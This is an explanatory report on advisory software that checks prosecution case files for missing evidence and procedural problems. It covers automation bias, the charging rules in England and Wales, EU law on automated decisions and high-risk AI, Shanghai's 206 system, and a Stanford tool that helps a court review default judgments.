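# Software that checks prosecution case files for missing evidence and procedural problems: design limits and automation bias

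## What prosecutors decide and how software can advise them

A public prosecutor decides whether to bring a suspect before a court and for what offence. The prosecutor makes this charging decision from a case file, which contains the statements, exhibits, forms and records that investigators pass on. These files often arrive incomplete. Software can report that a required item is missing, that a deadline may have passed or that one file needs attention before another, while leaving every decision about the case to the prosecutor.

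People who work with automated tools tend to rely on the output instead of checking for themselves, even when other information contradicts it. Psychologists call this automation bias. The value of a file-checking tool therefore depends on how prosecutors use it as well as on the program.

### A theft file on its way to the prosecutor

England and Wales are a useful example because the rules on what a file must contain are public. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) makes the charging decision in more serious or contested cases, and the police make it in the rest. The CPS's *Director's Guidance on Charging, sixth edition* (2020) includes the National File Standard, which lists the minimum material required at each stage of a case. The seventh edition came out in November 2026, but the sixth was in force when inspectors examined the files discussed below.

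In an invented case, a man picks up a rucksack from beside a café table and walks out. The owner and a waiter see him, and a camera above the door records him leaving. An officer who watches the recording thinks she recognises him, and the police arrest him. In interview he says he was across town. The police can charge most shoplifting themselves, along with many other thefts where they expect a guilty plea. This suspect denies everything and the rucksack was not shop stock, so the police must send the file to the CPS.

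The investigator, known as the officer in the case, now assembles the file. It needs the statements of the owner and the waiter, the relevant extract of the recording, an officer's summary of that extract with counter times, and the suspect's previous convictions. Because the suspect disputes being the thief, it also needs the witnesses' first descriptions of the man they saw and a note of whether those descriptions match him. The file must also include schedules of unused material, which list everything relevant that the police gathered but do not plan to use as evidence. The prosecution needs these schedules because it must disclose exculpatory material, which is evidence that helps the defence or weakens the prosecution case. The standard does not normally require routine statements about the arrest or about who handled an exhibit and when.

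HMCPSI and HMICFRS's *Joint case building by the police and Crown Prosecution Service* (2025), a report by the official inspectorates of prosecutors and of the police, describes what happens to the file next. A police supervisor checks it first. Every force the inspectors visited also had gatekeepers, with widely varying powers, who compare files with the standard before submission. The file then goes to the CPS through a digital link. Administrative staff, not lawyers, check that the core documents are there, a step the CPS calls triage. A prosecutor reads the file only after this check.

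Suppose the officer forgot to attach the recording. If the triage staff notice, they reject the file and tell the police what is missing. They should not reject a file when the suspect is in custody, because the prosecutor then has three hours to decide. If they overlook the gap, the prosecutor may find it and send the police an action plan, which is a list of tasks with deadlines. When the suspect is not in custody, the CPS has 28 days to make the charging decision. An action plan ends that period, and a new 28 days begins when the police reply.

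### The charging decision

The Crown Prosecution Service's *The Code for Crown Prosecutors* sets out the two-stage Full Code Test, which prosecutors in England and Wales normally apply. At the evidential stage, the prosecutor must find enough evidence for a "realistic prospect of conviction" against each suspect on each charge. This means that a reasonable court applying the law properly would be more likely than not to convict. The court must be sure of guilt, which is a higher standard, so a prosecutor can correctly charge someone whom the court then acquits.

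The prosecutor considers whether a court would admit the evidence, whether it is reliable and credible, and whether any other material could change that assessment, including material that nobody has examined yet. The prosecutor also considers the likely defence, which in the rucksack case is mistaken identity. That means checking how clear the recording is, how long the owner had the man in view, and whether the waiter first described a beard that the suspect does not have. If the evidence is not strong enough, the case must stop, however serious the offence.

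A case that passes moves to the public interest stage. The prosecutor weighs the seriousness of the offence, the suspect's culpability, the harm to the victim, the suspect's age and maturity, the effect on the community, whether prosecution is proportionate, and whether a trial would expose sources of information that need protection. Prosecution usually follows unless the factors against it outweigh those in favour. If the suspect had been sixteen, admitted the theft and returned the rucksack, a caution might have been enough. A separate Threshold Test allows an earlier charge in a narrow group of cases where the police have substantial grounds to oppose bail and expect further evidence.

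The United States has no single national test for charging, and the constitutional minimum, probable cause, is a lower standard than a realistic prospect of conviction. German law requires prosecutors to charge when the evidence is sufficient, though exceptions cover many minor offences.

This process involves three separate questions: whether an item is present, whether the evidence is sufficient, and whether the person should be prosecuted. Much of the trouble with file-checking tools comes from confusing these questions. A language model can write a fluent opinion on all three, but a completeness check covers only the first.

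A complete file may not be enough to support a charge. The rucksack file may contain every item on the list, but the case still fails if the recording shows a hooded figure from behind. However, under the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance, a prosecutor can charge while evidence is outstanding if the missing material is unlikely to affect the outcome of the test. In exceptional circumstances, the prosecutor can charge without seeing a recording, based on a detailed statement from an officer who has watched it, provided that someone reviews the recording within seven days of charge. Software could then correctly flag the recording as missing even though the prosecutor was right to charge.

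The decision whether to prosecute at all is even harder to reduce to a checklist. Mike Holley, a district attorney in Texas, told the Utah news outlet KSL (2026) that the right outcome could be very different for a teenager who steals a tie for a job interview than for someone who steals for the thrill of it. Yet the two case files might hold the same documents and support the same charge.

### Checks, alerts and priority lists

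Advisory tools for case files produce three main kinds of output. A completeness check tests whether the file contains each item required for the offence or procedure. On the rucksack file, it might report that the exhibit list names a recording but no video is attached, which anyone can confirm in a minute by opening the folder.

A procedural alert is a warning that a time limit, form or legal step may have been missed. In the rucksack file, the suspect disputes being the man the witnesses saw, so the police should normally hold an identification procedure, in which a witness tries to pick out the person they saw. If the file contains no record of one, the tool can raise an alert. The missing record may not be an error, because the police can skip the procedure when it would serve no useful purpose. An offence that only a magistrates' court can try generally has a six-month time limit. Theft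 can be tried in either a magistrates' court or the Crown Court and has no such limit, so a tool that applied the six-month rule to this file would raise a false alert.

A priority list ranks open cases to suggest which to look at first. Suppose the police add the recording and resubmit the rucksack file. HMCPSI and HMICFRS found that in some forces reworked files went to the back of the gatekeepers' queue with no prioritisation, and in one force the backlog averaged ten weeks. Some files elsewhere had waited up to 15 months, and in some cases the six-month limit ran out before the police submitted the file. A priority list could move the rucksack file up because it needs only one further check, but keep it below a minor offence in its fifth month. The file's position would not indicate how strong the evidence is.

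### Two ways to go wrong on the same file

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. One is the omission error, in which a person misses a problem because the tool did not flag it. For example, the video attached to the rucksack file might come from the right camera but the wrong hour. The tool would match the video to the exhibit list and raise no flag. A prosecutor who would once have opened the video might then rely on the clean result and charge after reading only the officer's written summary.

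A commission error means acting on a flag or recommendation that is wrong. Here the correct video is in the file, but the tool reports it missing because the police saved it under an unexpected name. The prosecutor sends an action plan without checking the folder, and the case is delayed by weeks. Such unnecessary requests also happen without software. In 14.0% of the files that HMCPSI and HMICFRS examined, the CPS asked before charge for material that the police had already supplied.

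Automation bias occurs when a person could have noticed a tool's fault but did not look; the fault alone is not automation bias. Psychologists have studied why people fail to look since the 1990s, first among pilots. Wrong flags are easier to discover than missing ones. If the tool wrongly flags a video as missing, an annoyed police officer can point to it. Nobody complains when the tool fails to raise a flag, and the prosecutor can verify a clean result only by reading the file, which is the work they hoped to avoid.

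### Why offices want the tools anyway

The main argument for software is that the manual process works badly. For their July 2025 report, HMCPSI and HMICFRS examined 120 files, ten from each of 12 police forces across six CPS areas, chosen at random within set criteria. Inspectors from both bodies compared their judgements on each case. CPS triage staff had accepted 69.3% of files at first submission, but the inspectors judged that only 40.6% met the National File Standard. Staff had wrongly accepted 31.7% of files and wrongly rejected 3%.

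Only 101 of the files in the sample went through triage. The percentages fit that total, so the counts below are calculated from it.

| First triage decision | Met the standard | Fell short | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 38 | 32 | 70 |
| Rejected | 3 | 28 | 31 |
| Total | 41 | 60 | 101 |

So triage, a manual completeness check, stopped fewer than half of the deficient files. Nearly half of the files that passed triage and reached a prosecutor should have failed. Police leaders had used the acceptance rate as a main measure of file quality, with a target of 80%, but in this sample it overstated quality by almost 30 percentage points.

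The sample is small, and the inspectors picked only cases that had ended in a charge and reached a first hearing, leaving out those where the police expected a guilty plea. The sample cannot show how triage performs on files that prosecutors later drop.

Prosecutors did not reliably catch problems that triage had let through. In 70.7% of cases, they failed to request at least one action that the inspectors thought necessary. A completeness check could help when the missed action concerned an absent document, but not when it concerned a new line of inquiry. The inspection does not establish whether a pass at triage made prosecutors less careful, which designers should want to know.

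The most common reason for rejection was that the CPS system had not correctly received the material, often because the police had named a document wrongly. Some staff rejected such files because searching for the document took too long. Otherwise, the main gaps were missing exhibits and statements and incomplete disclosure schedules, all of which a program could look for. But in one force, officers had been working from an incorrect checklist that the CPS itself had supplied, which made rejection almost certain. A program using that checklist would have repeated the mistake on every file. The underlying guidance was also hard to use. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Condensed charging guidance helps to improve case file quality* reports that the CPS cut it from 66 pages to eight after hearing that the format was not working for many in policing.

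Delay is the other argument. *Progression of cases submitted by the police to the CPS* (Hopkins, Ayres and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,002 files from four forces. Where the outcome was known, prosecutors decided 56% of cases on the first submission and sent the rest back. One action plan typically added 51 days. Seven in ten first action plans included requests for material that was available but missing from the file, which a completeness check should catch. But almost all first plans also included requests for additional evidence, so a perfect check would have shortened many plans and removed few.

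The Home Office's *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms* cites an estimate that officers spent about 532,000 hours in 2022/23 on disclosure work and case files that the CPS then marked for no further action. A completeness check would not recover those hours and might add to them by prompting officers to perfect files that were never going to pass the evidential stage. An earlier human judgement that the evidence is too weak would save the time.

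The British government is mainly funding a related kind of tool, used to triage, disclose and summarise digital evidence. In July 2026 the Home Office accepted key recommendations from an independent review of disclosure by the barrister Jonathan Fisher, including new legislation to let police use AI to review evidence. Officers currently write a summary by hand for every item that could be relevant, and an average fraud case contains more than four million documents. The Home Office's *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime* describes pilots in up to ten forces, with all forces to follow in 2027. PoliceAI, a national centre launched in June 2026 with £75 million over three years, is to run the pilots.

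Police use these tools to prepare material for the case file, so a check of the finished file can miss the tools' errors. If an automated summary leaves out a message that helps the defence, the disclosure schedule will still be present and will still pass a completeness check. Thorne, in *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (2026), reports that the head of PoliceAI has since told forces to pause some uses of generative AI in criminal justice work, including the preparation of court statements. Thorne also points out that these tools save less time if a person must check every significant claim against the original evidence.

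Sim Gill, the district attorney of Salt Lake County, Utah, described his office's use of AI to KSL in October 2026. Five officers at a 45-minute call can leave prosecutors with nearly four hours of body-camera video, he said. The office uses AI to make searchable transcripts and point lawyers to moments that may matter, which the lawyers then watch. It also uses AI for legal research inside closed systems. It does not use AI to write court motions, and Gill said it would not delegate charging decisions. He worries that lawyers who rely on AI could become "cognitively lazy".

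This is one official's description and includes no error rates, but it shows that lawyers save time by not watching the unflagged video. A lawyer who watches every flagged moment can catch a wrong flag, but an omission error would be in the video that nobody watches.

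## Deciding what the tool may and may not say

An office that wants a file-checking tool should first specify every message the program can show, the facts each message is based on, and what happens to the file afterwards. Engineers cannot write this specification alone, because it determines how much software may shape the charging decision, and that choice belongs to the prosecution service. An office that buys a finished product makes the same choice when it decides which features to switch off.

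Language models make a specification harder to enforce. An older program could show only the messages its programmers had written. A language model with access to the case file will answer any question a prosecutor types, including whether the evidence is enough to charge. A rule in the staff handbook is unlikely to prevent this when prosecutors are busy. If the office does not want automated opinions on sufficiency, the program itself has to restrict the model to a fixed set of outputs.

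### From finding a document to recommending a charge

Some outputs influence the outcome much more than others. The table puts seven of them in order, using invented messages about the stolen rucksack. Outputs further down the table replace more of the prosecutor's own reasoning and generally take more work to check.

| Output | Message on the rucksack file | What the prosecutor still has to decide |
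|---|---|---|
| Locating a document | "Waiter's statement: folder 3" | What the statement proves, and everything else |
| Reporting an item absent | "No video attached for exhibit 2" | Whether it is really absent, and whether that matters here |
| Reporting a possible breach | "No record of an identification procedure" | Whether the rule applied, whether anyone broke it and what follows |
| Scoring the file | "92% complete" | Which item is missing and how much the case depends on it |
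| Rating evidential strength | "Identification evidence: weak" | Whether to agree, after weighing the same evidence again |
| Predicting conviction | "Probability of conviction: 38%" | Whether the figure fits this case and whether the case meets the legal test |
| Recommending a charge | "Charge with theft" | Whether to depart from the recommendation |

A prosecutor can open the folder to check where a document is or whether it is missing. Checking a possible breach takes a little longer, and the tool's wording matters. "No record of an identification procedure" describes the file, whereas "The police failed to hold an identification procedure" accuses the police, perhaps wrongly, since the rules do not always require the procedure.

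A score hides which items are missing. If the office requires twelve items and the program finds eleven, the file scores 92%, whether the missing item is the recording of the theft or a routine form. A prosecutor can easily read that number as a grade for the case, although it doesn't measure whether the evidence is sufficient.

A strength rating is a judgement about whether the evidence is sufficient. To rate the identification evidence as weak, the program has to assess the recording and the witnesses' descriptions, which is much of the evidential stage of the Full Code Test. A prosecutor has to repeat that assessment to check the rating, so the rating mainly saves time for prosecutors who don't check it.

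A predicted probability of conviction resembles the test in England and Wales even more closely, but the test is based on what a reasonable court would do, whereas a program trained on past cases bases its prediction on what real courts did. If juries in one area have rarely convicted in rape cases where the two people knew each other, the program will give similar cases a low probability and carry that reluctance into charging decisions. The training data also contain no verdicts for cases that prosecutors dropped, so the program has the least data on weak files, where a prediction would matter most.

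A recommended charge takes in the public interest as well. The prosecutor can refuse it, but is now reviewing somebody else's answer.

An office with no test results of its own should probably let the tool flag possible breaches but go no further. Messages up to that level each refer to something in the file or the rules that a person can look at.

### How a setting can decide a case

This order depends on the message being used only as information. Once an office attaches a consequence to the message, even a modest output can determine the outcome of a case without anyone announcing a decision.

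A rule might return to the police every file that scores below 90%. If twelve items are required, a file missing one scores 92% and passes, while a file missing two scores 83% and goes back. The rucksack file would then reach a prosecutor without its recording, but would go back to the police if it had the recording and lacked two minor forms. Whoever set the threshold decided both outcomes, perhaps months earlier. Returning a file on a minor offence in its fifth month could push it past the six-month limit, ending the prosecution before anyone had considered the evidence. An automatic rule would also need the exception for suspects in custody, and any others that experienced staff apply without thinking.

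A default is harder to notice. If the screen opens with "return to police" already selected, the prosecutor has to change the selection to keep the file, and a tired prosecutor who clicks through sends it back. A pre-filled charge box works the same way.

A prosecutor may take a green tick to mean that the file is fit to charge, when it may mean only that the program found all twelve items. The message "12 of 12 items found, contents not checked" is uglier on a screen but harder to misread.

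Managers can change the meaning of an output without changing the software. If a completeness score replaced the triage acceptance rate as a target for the police, officers would have a reason to upload anything the software would mark as complete, including a blank page with the right file name. If managers count how often prosecutors override the tool, prosecutors become a little more reluctant to do so. The University of Oxford's *China*, an overview of AI in that country's criminal justice system, describes a related design in Jiangsu province. The high court's platform predicts a sentence, compares it with the actual one and triggers a warning when the difference exceeds a fixed threshold. A judge may be free to ignore the warning, but it still marks an unusual sentence as a possible mistake.

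In *Artificial Intelligence in Public Prosecution*, a set of guidelines from the Justice Studies Center of the Americas, Pizarro Zúñiga (2026) warns that discretion can move into the choice of data, the parameter settings and the code, where few people see it. An office should therefore treat a threshold as policy, and a named person should approve it, give reasons and record any change. Pizarro Zúñiga also wants offices to keep the input data, model version, result, human review and final decision for each relevant use. With those records, an auditor could find every file that went back to the police because someone raised the threshold from 90 to 95.

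### When a score counts as the decision

The European Union's highest court has ruled on a credit score that its producer described as mere information. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. After a bank refused a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. The agency outlined its method but withheld the weightings as a trade secret, and argued that its customers made the decisions.

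In December 2023 the Court of Justice held that producing such a score is itself an automated decision under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, when the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. The judges were worried about a gap in protection, because the bank making the decision could not explain the score and the agency that could explain it denied deciding anything.

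Police and prosecutors come under a separate law, the Law Enforcement Directive, when they handle personal data in criminal cases. Article 11 requires member states to prohibit decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them. National or EU law can authorise exceptions, but it must provide safeguards, including at least the right to have a human intervene. A prosecutor who reads the file and then charges has not relied solely on automation. But after SCHUFA, a defence lawyer could argue that a strength rating is itself the decision if prosecutors almost always follow it. The argument is plausible, but it is uncertain because the judgment interprets the GDPR, not the Directive.

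A list of missing documents should cause little legal difficulty. The automatic return rule is more open to legal challenge because it can leave a suspect under investigation for weeks longer, and a victim waiting, when no person has looked at the file. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether this delay significantly affects either of them.

The Court gave no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. An office can measure how often its decisions match the tool's output, and how often prosecutors open the underlying evidence before they agree with it. The match rate alone would not be enough to show strong reliance, since prosecutors should usually agree with good advice.

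### High-risk and exempt tools under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on systems it classes as high-risk, including those for certain law enforcement uses listed in Annex III. The Act does not govern a CPS prosecutor in England, but the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are useful to designers anywhere because they contain many worked examples that resemble file checking.

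Annex III covers evaluating the reliability of evidence during an investigation or prosecution. Under the guidelines, this includes testing whether a recording is authentic and whether a witness's statement is consistent with itself and with known facts, but not searching, indexing, transcribing or building timelines. A program that finds every description of the rucksack thief is therefore a search tool, while one that warns that the waiter described a beard and the suspect has none is comparing evidence and may well be high-risk. Many designers would think of that warning as a small extra feature. Checking a form for mismatched dates is treated more leniently, as a clerical task.

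Article 6(3) exempts some tools that would otherwise be high-risk, if they do not materially influence the decision. The tool must do one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, prepare for an assessment, improve work that a person has already completed, or detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions. The European Commission gives several examples close to a completeness check. A tool can qualify if it flags incomplete forms for return to the applicant, checks that a probation officer has filled in every field of a risk assessment, or pre-sorts records for a case file.

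The guidelines are stricter about tools that score or rank material, or label it more or less useful, because these generally do more than a narrow procedural task. A specific recommendation on a case is too close to the decision to count as preparation. Profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone's characteristics or likely behaviour, removes the exemption altogether. A tool that needs the exemption is therefore more likely to qualify if it produces a plain list of missing items than if it turns that list into a weighted score.

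The fact that a human makes the final decision, which suppliers often point out, makes little difference to how a tool is classified. According to the European Commission, a provider cannot escape the high-risk category just by requiring human involvement, although the human's role may help to show that the tool's task is narrow or preparatory. A provider also cannot escape it by splitting a system into harmless-looking modules if their joint output influences individual decisions.

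A system's intended purpose also includes the uses the provider describes in sales materials. The European Commission does not consider a disclaimer in the terms of service enough if the rest of the presentation promotes a high-risk use. A buyer that changes the purpose can take on the provider's duties. An office would run that risk if it bought a search tool and began using it to grade witnesses' credibility.

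Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Article names. Awareness is a modest requirement, and Article 14 contains no test of whether the overseers catch wrong advice.

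Annex III has no law enforcement entry for tools that recommend a charge. Such a tool could fall under a separate entry for systems that help judicial authorities apply the law to facts, but the European Commission would make that depend partly on how independent the country's prosecutors are. It points to rulings on the European Arrest Warrant, including one from 2019 in which the Court of Justice held that German prosecutors' offices were too exposed to government influence to issue such warrants. The same charging tool might therefore fall under the judicial entry in one country but not in another. Most charging tools would probably also assess the reliability of evidence or profile the suspect, and either function would bring them under Annex III anyway.

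The Act covers only systems that infer how to produce their outputs, so a checklist with fixed, hand-written rules may fall outside it. The 90% return rule could be programmed this way and would still decide cases.

The high-risk duties do not yet apply to tools of this kind. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, and under the amended *Article 113* they begin on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to plan for another extension, because lawmakers chose a fixed date. Systems already in use by then must comply only if their design changes significantly, but the European Commission notes that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A prosecution service that launched a high-risk tool in the autumn of 2027 could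 therefore run it for nearly three years before the duties applied.

Providers that rely on the Article 6(3) exemption must still document their assessment and register the system in an EU database, although the amended rules require less information. The provider makes that assessment itself, so a buyer should ask to see it. The draft classification guidelines could change, and they will not bind the courts. Salgado Areias and Sousa Costa, in *Classification of high risk AI systems*, give 23 July 2026 as the end of the consultation.

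### Guidance for prosecutors in the Americas

In the United States, the limits come largely from duties that prosecutors already have. In *Hardwiring Justice*, a commentary for prosecutors, Wallace (2026) accepts tools that find patterns, flag inconsistencies or help to manage workload, but not tools that determine charges, recommend sentence enhancements by default or drive decisions not to prosecute without human review. In the EU, by contrast, flagging inconsistencies could make a tool high-risk, and the European examples hardly cover defaults.

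Wallace also rules out letting software determine what counts as Brady material, the exculpatory material that American prosecutors must disclose under a 1963 Supreme Court ruling. A file-checking tool therefore may not report "no exculpatory material found". If that message were wrong, the defence might never learn of the evidence. The tool may still report that a disclosure schedule is missing.

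Wallace holds the prosecutor accountable for mistakes in work done with AI, whatever the system recommended. Assigning responsibility this way does not make the mistakes easier to notice.

Pizarro Zúñiga defines the high-risk category more broadly. It includes tools that support charging or guide decisions to dismiss or prioritise cases, as well as summaries that prosecutors use to build their theory of a case. It also includes early decisions based on an expired time limit. A deadline alert that tells a prosecutor to check a date is minor, but by this standard it becomes high-risk if the office uses it to close files.

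The Council on Criminal Justice, an American policy organisation, published a framework in March 2026 to help agencies decide whether and how to buy and use AI. The council's *Critical Case Studies* (2026) apply the framework to software that drafts police reports, general-purpose AI for public defenders and classification tools in prisons. None of the case studies covers prosecutors, but they can still apply the council's point that the same technology raises different questions depending on who uses it, for what purpose and with how much capacity for oversight. An officer who sees "no video attached" before sending the rucksack file can attach the video, but if a prosecutor sees the message three weeks later, it may lead to an action plan.

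### How Shanghai's 206 system grew

Shanghai's 206 system began with checks for missing and faulty evidence. It now helps prosecutors and judges with detention and sentencing.

The Shanghai High People's Court developed the system with iFlytek, a Chinese technology company, as part of an effort to prevent wrongful convictions. Zhou (2017) described the trial in a China Daily article, *AI takes a look at legal evidence*. The court had set standards of evidence for 18 criminal charges. Officials had used the archives of nearly 600 major cases of homicide, intentional injury, robbery and kidnapping to list 30 indispensable pieces of evidence and 235 standards for verifying them. Technicians also entered 17,000 documents from old cases, including notices asking the police to reinvestigate, so that the system could learn to recognise likely problems.

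The court reported that the system reviewed 60 cases in its first month and correctly identified 48 flaws. This is encouraging but hard to interpret, because the court built the system itself and did not report how many flaws the system missed or how often it wrongly flagged sound evidence. Finding 48 flaws would be excellent if the files contained 50, but would mean missing about three quarters of them if there were 200.

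From the beginning, the project's specification included judgements about the evidence as part of finding flaws. An iFlytek product manager told Zhou that the system needed a standard for what evidence is essential, what makes a complete chain of evidence and whether the evidence can prove the case. The last of these is a question of sufficiency. The court's president also wanted the system to find contradictory evidence and alert the officers handling the case.

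More than 400 officials from the courts, the prosecution service and the police advised about 300 iFlytek staff during development, according to the University of Oxford overview. One early function checked whether the police had submitted each required piece of evidence. No completeness check can rule out that the police fabricated or omitted evidence, although a Shanghai police officer said in 2019 that the software had made both impossible. If the police never record that a witness exists, the file shows no gap, and a fabricated statement can pass the check just as a true one can.

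The system, now in its fourth version, also learns from past cases to predict and recommend sentences. Courts and other judicial bodies in several provinces, including Anhui, Guizhou and Henan, have adopted similar iFlytek systems. *Access to technology, access to justice*, by the legal scholars Wu and Lin (2025), examines three ways Shanghai's courts and prosecutors use the 206 system. According to their own summary of the research, *When Algorithms Meet Justice*, a prosecutor with a theft case can within minutes receive similar precedents, a suggestion on whether to detain the suspect and a likely sentence. The sentencing function uses more than 50 variables, including the suspect's employment history and whether the victim has forgiven the accused.

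Auditors can check for those variables among a tool's inputs. A program that looks for missing exhibits does not need a suspect's employment history. If a field like that appears, someone has probably widened the tool's purpose, regardless of how its name or manual describes it.

China's official rules do little to stop such growth. The Supreme People's Court's 2022 guidance on judicial AI allows the technology only to assist. Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026) reports that the court's president repeated in March 2026 that AI must keep an "assistive" role and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility. But the 206 system counted as assistive when it checked for missing evidence, and it still counts as assistive now that it recommends sentences, so a limit on scope has to name the permitted outputs.

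### Faster cases and more agreement

Wu and Lin used data from Shanghai's prosecution service to compare cases handled with and without the system. Cases with AI assistance took 23% less time. Judges accepted 75.8% of the sentencing recommendations that prosecutors made with the system, compared with 65.6% of those made without it.

The recommendations may have improved, since some prosecutors probably estimate the usual sentence less accurately than a program that has processed thousands of judgments. But the system learned from past verdicts, so it should be good at predicting what judges usually do. A judge can accept a recommendation because it matches the usual sentence, even when that sentence is wrong for the case.

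Judges use the 206 system too. Suppose it suggests three years in a case that deserves two. The prosecutor recommends three, the judge sees the same suggestion and agrees, and the recommendation is counted as accepted. Without the system, the prosecutor and judge might have disagreed and looked at the case again. If both rely on the system, the acceptance rate would rise whether or not its advice was sound.

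The mix of cases could also matter. Wu and Lin do not say in their summary which cases prosecutors handled with the system. If prosecutors used it more for routine cases, those would have gone faster and met less resistance anyway. The same applies to cases in which the defendant pleads guilty in return for leniency, because Chinese law generally requires courts to adopt the prosecutor's recommendation in such cases.

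To separate these explanations, researchers would need judges who could not see the system's output, or an independent panel to assess the sentences. The figures are good evidence that cases moved faster and that prosecutors and judges agreed more often, but weak evidence that sentences improved. They don't measure how well the system finds missing evidence, since acceptance concerns only the recommended sentence.

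Wu and Lin's fieldwork gives some support to the idea of shared reliance. They describe an anchoring effect, in which the first number a person sees pulls later judgements towards it. Prosecutors who had seen the recommended sentence found it very hard to depart from it, even when the details of the case might have justified doing so. Wu and Lin suggest having judges form an initial opinion before they consult the system. They also found that responsibility for mistakes became blurred. People could blame the algorithm, its developer, the prosecutor or the judge, although officially only judges are responsible.

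Defence lawyers have no access to the system, cannot challenge its algorithms and often do not know that prosecutors are using it. Its suppliers treat its workings as trade secrets, as SCHUFA did with its weightings. About 87% of criminal cases in China now go through the plea leniency procedure, and Wu and Lin report that prosecutors may show defendants the prediction during negotiations. They might tell a defendant that the system predicts a sentence of three to five years and offer to recommend the lower end in return for a guilty plea. The defendant then has to weigh a prediction that no defence lawyer can test, before any judge has considered the case. Wu and Lin would give the defence access to the same tools.

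## Building a completeness check

An office that lets its tool report missing items must still define what counts as missing. Someone must turn each legal rule into questions that a program can answer. For each question, the program must find the right page, give an answer and show which passage supports it.

One of the most fully documented examples is a civil court tool, the Default Assistant, which checks requests for default judgment in debt cases. Researchers at Stanford University built it with judges and research attorneys of the Superior Court of Los Angeles County. A court can enter a default judgment when the defendant never responds to the lawsuit, so no opposing party checks the plaintiff's papers for gaps. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes the tool, an audit of the court's past decisions and a test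 of the tool with law students.

### What the court had missed

The plaintiffs in these cases are debt buyers, companies that purchase unpaid debts from lenders. Only 6% of defendants in the court's debt collection cases respond. Court staff review as many as 30,000 requests a year and spend about four minutes on each, although the average file has 55 pages and the law sets more than a dozen requirements.

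For the audit, law students re-read 188 files in which the court had granted judgment. Three students read each file separately, taking about 14 minutes per reading, and the answer key used their majority answer on each requirement. Worledge and colleagues sorted the errors into three grades. In 4% of the cases, a major defect should have prevented judgment, for example because the plaintiff had sued too late or left out essential evidence. In 10%, the plaintiff's figures did not match and the court should have awarded less. In 32%, the court should have required the plaintiff to correct the papers first. If the 4% held across the whole caseload, the court would be granting more than a thousand judgments a year that it should refuse.

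These rates depend on small numbers, since 4% of 188 is about eight files. An earlier version of the study, *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (2026), audited only 100 judgments and found that 4% needed a lower award, compared with 10% in the later version. The students' agreement with each other, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.50 to 0.77 on the five requirements where they found any defects, with 1 being perfect agreement. Because their answers form the answer key, their disagreement limits how certain the tool's results can be.

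Before anyone writes code, a prosecution office could usefully grade its requirements by how serious it would be to fail each one. A missing recording can end a case, whereas a wrong reference number can be corrected with an email.

### Turning a rule into questions

The Default Assistant covers seven requirements, which the legal experts and court staff agreed over several rounds of revision.

| Requirement | What the file must show |
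|---|---|
| Request matches complaint | The plaintiff is not asking for more than the original complaint did |
| Agreement to the debt | A contract or a monthly statement that shows the defendant used the account |
| Sworn declaration | A statement under penalty of perjury by someone who knows the business records |
| Balance | The amount owed when the lender wrote off the debt, with sworn evidence |
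| Last payment date | The date, sworn evidence for it, and a lawsuit within four years of it |
| Debtor's address | The name and last known address in the lender's records, with sworn evidence |
| Chain of title | Every company that has bought the debt since the write-off, with sworn evidence |

Most of these are still too broad for a program to check in one step. A file meets the last-payment requirement only if the complaint states the date, a sworn record supports it, and the plaintiff sued in time. To check these three parts, the program has to find a sentence, compare two documents and subtract one date from another. Ordinary code can do the subtraction reliably once it has the right dates, so a designer has no reason to leave it to a language model.

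The same method works on the rucksack file, up to a point. Under the Theft Act 1968, theft means dishonestly appropriating property that belongs to someone else, with the intention of permanently depriving them of it. Police call the facts they must establish for an offence the "points to prove". *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026) lists 15 tasks that police in England and Wales could give to language models, including identifying any points to prove that are missing from a witness statement. On the rucksack file, a model might check whether the owner's statement says that the bag was hers and that she let nobody take it.

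Because the suspect denies being the thief, the program must also look for the first descriptions of the thief, the note comparing them with him, and a record of an identification procedure or a reason for not holding one. The office would probably need none of these if he had admitted taking the bag, so the program must detect the denial before it can identify what is missing. If it wrongly classifies the interview as a confession, it will skip all three checks and won't report any of these items as missing.

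These questions are all about whether something is present. Whether the waiter's description is good enough does not belong on the list, because that is a question of sufficiency.

Someone also needs to be responsible for updating the list, because rules change. The Default Assistant reflects the court's requirements as of September 2025, and several of the court's judges are already considering a stricter approach to hearsay. The developers made it possible to add or remove one requirement without rewriting the others, but they concede that putting rules into software makes them harder to change later. In England, a tool built on the sixth edition of the charging guidance would have needed a review when the seventh came out.

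### Quoting first and answering second

The Default Assistant converts each document, including scanned pages, to text and preserves table layouts. It stores the text page by page in a database searchable by meaning and by exact words. For each part of a requirement, it retrieves the four or ten pages that seem most relevant. This approach, in which a language model answers from documents found by a search, is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

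The model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, first copies out the quotations and tables that bear on the question. Ordinary code looks for each one in the original file, replaces the model's copy with the exact source text and discards any it cannot find. The model then writes "satisfied" or "not satisfied", with a short explanation based on the remaining passages. In one example, the assistant reports that the complaint gives the last payment date as 4 December 2022 and cites the sentence on page 2. The reviewer can open that page and see the passage highlighted.

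This order makes it hard for the model to invent a quotation, but a real quotation can still be the wrong one. For example, a complaint may state one date on page 2, while a record attached to it gives a different date on page 40. If the search returns only page 2, the citation will look correct even though the model has missed the conflicting date.

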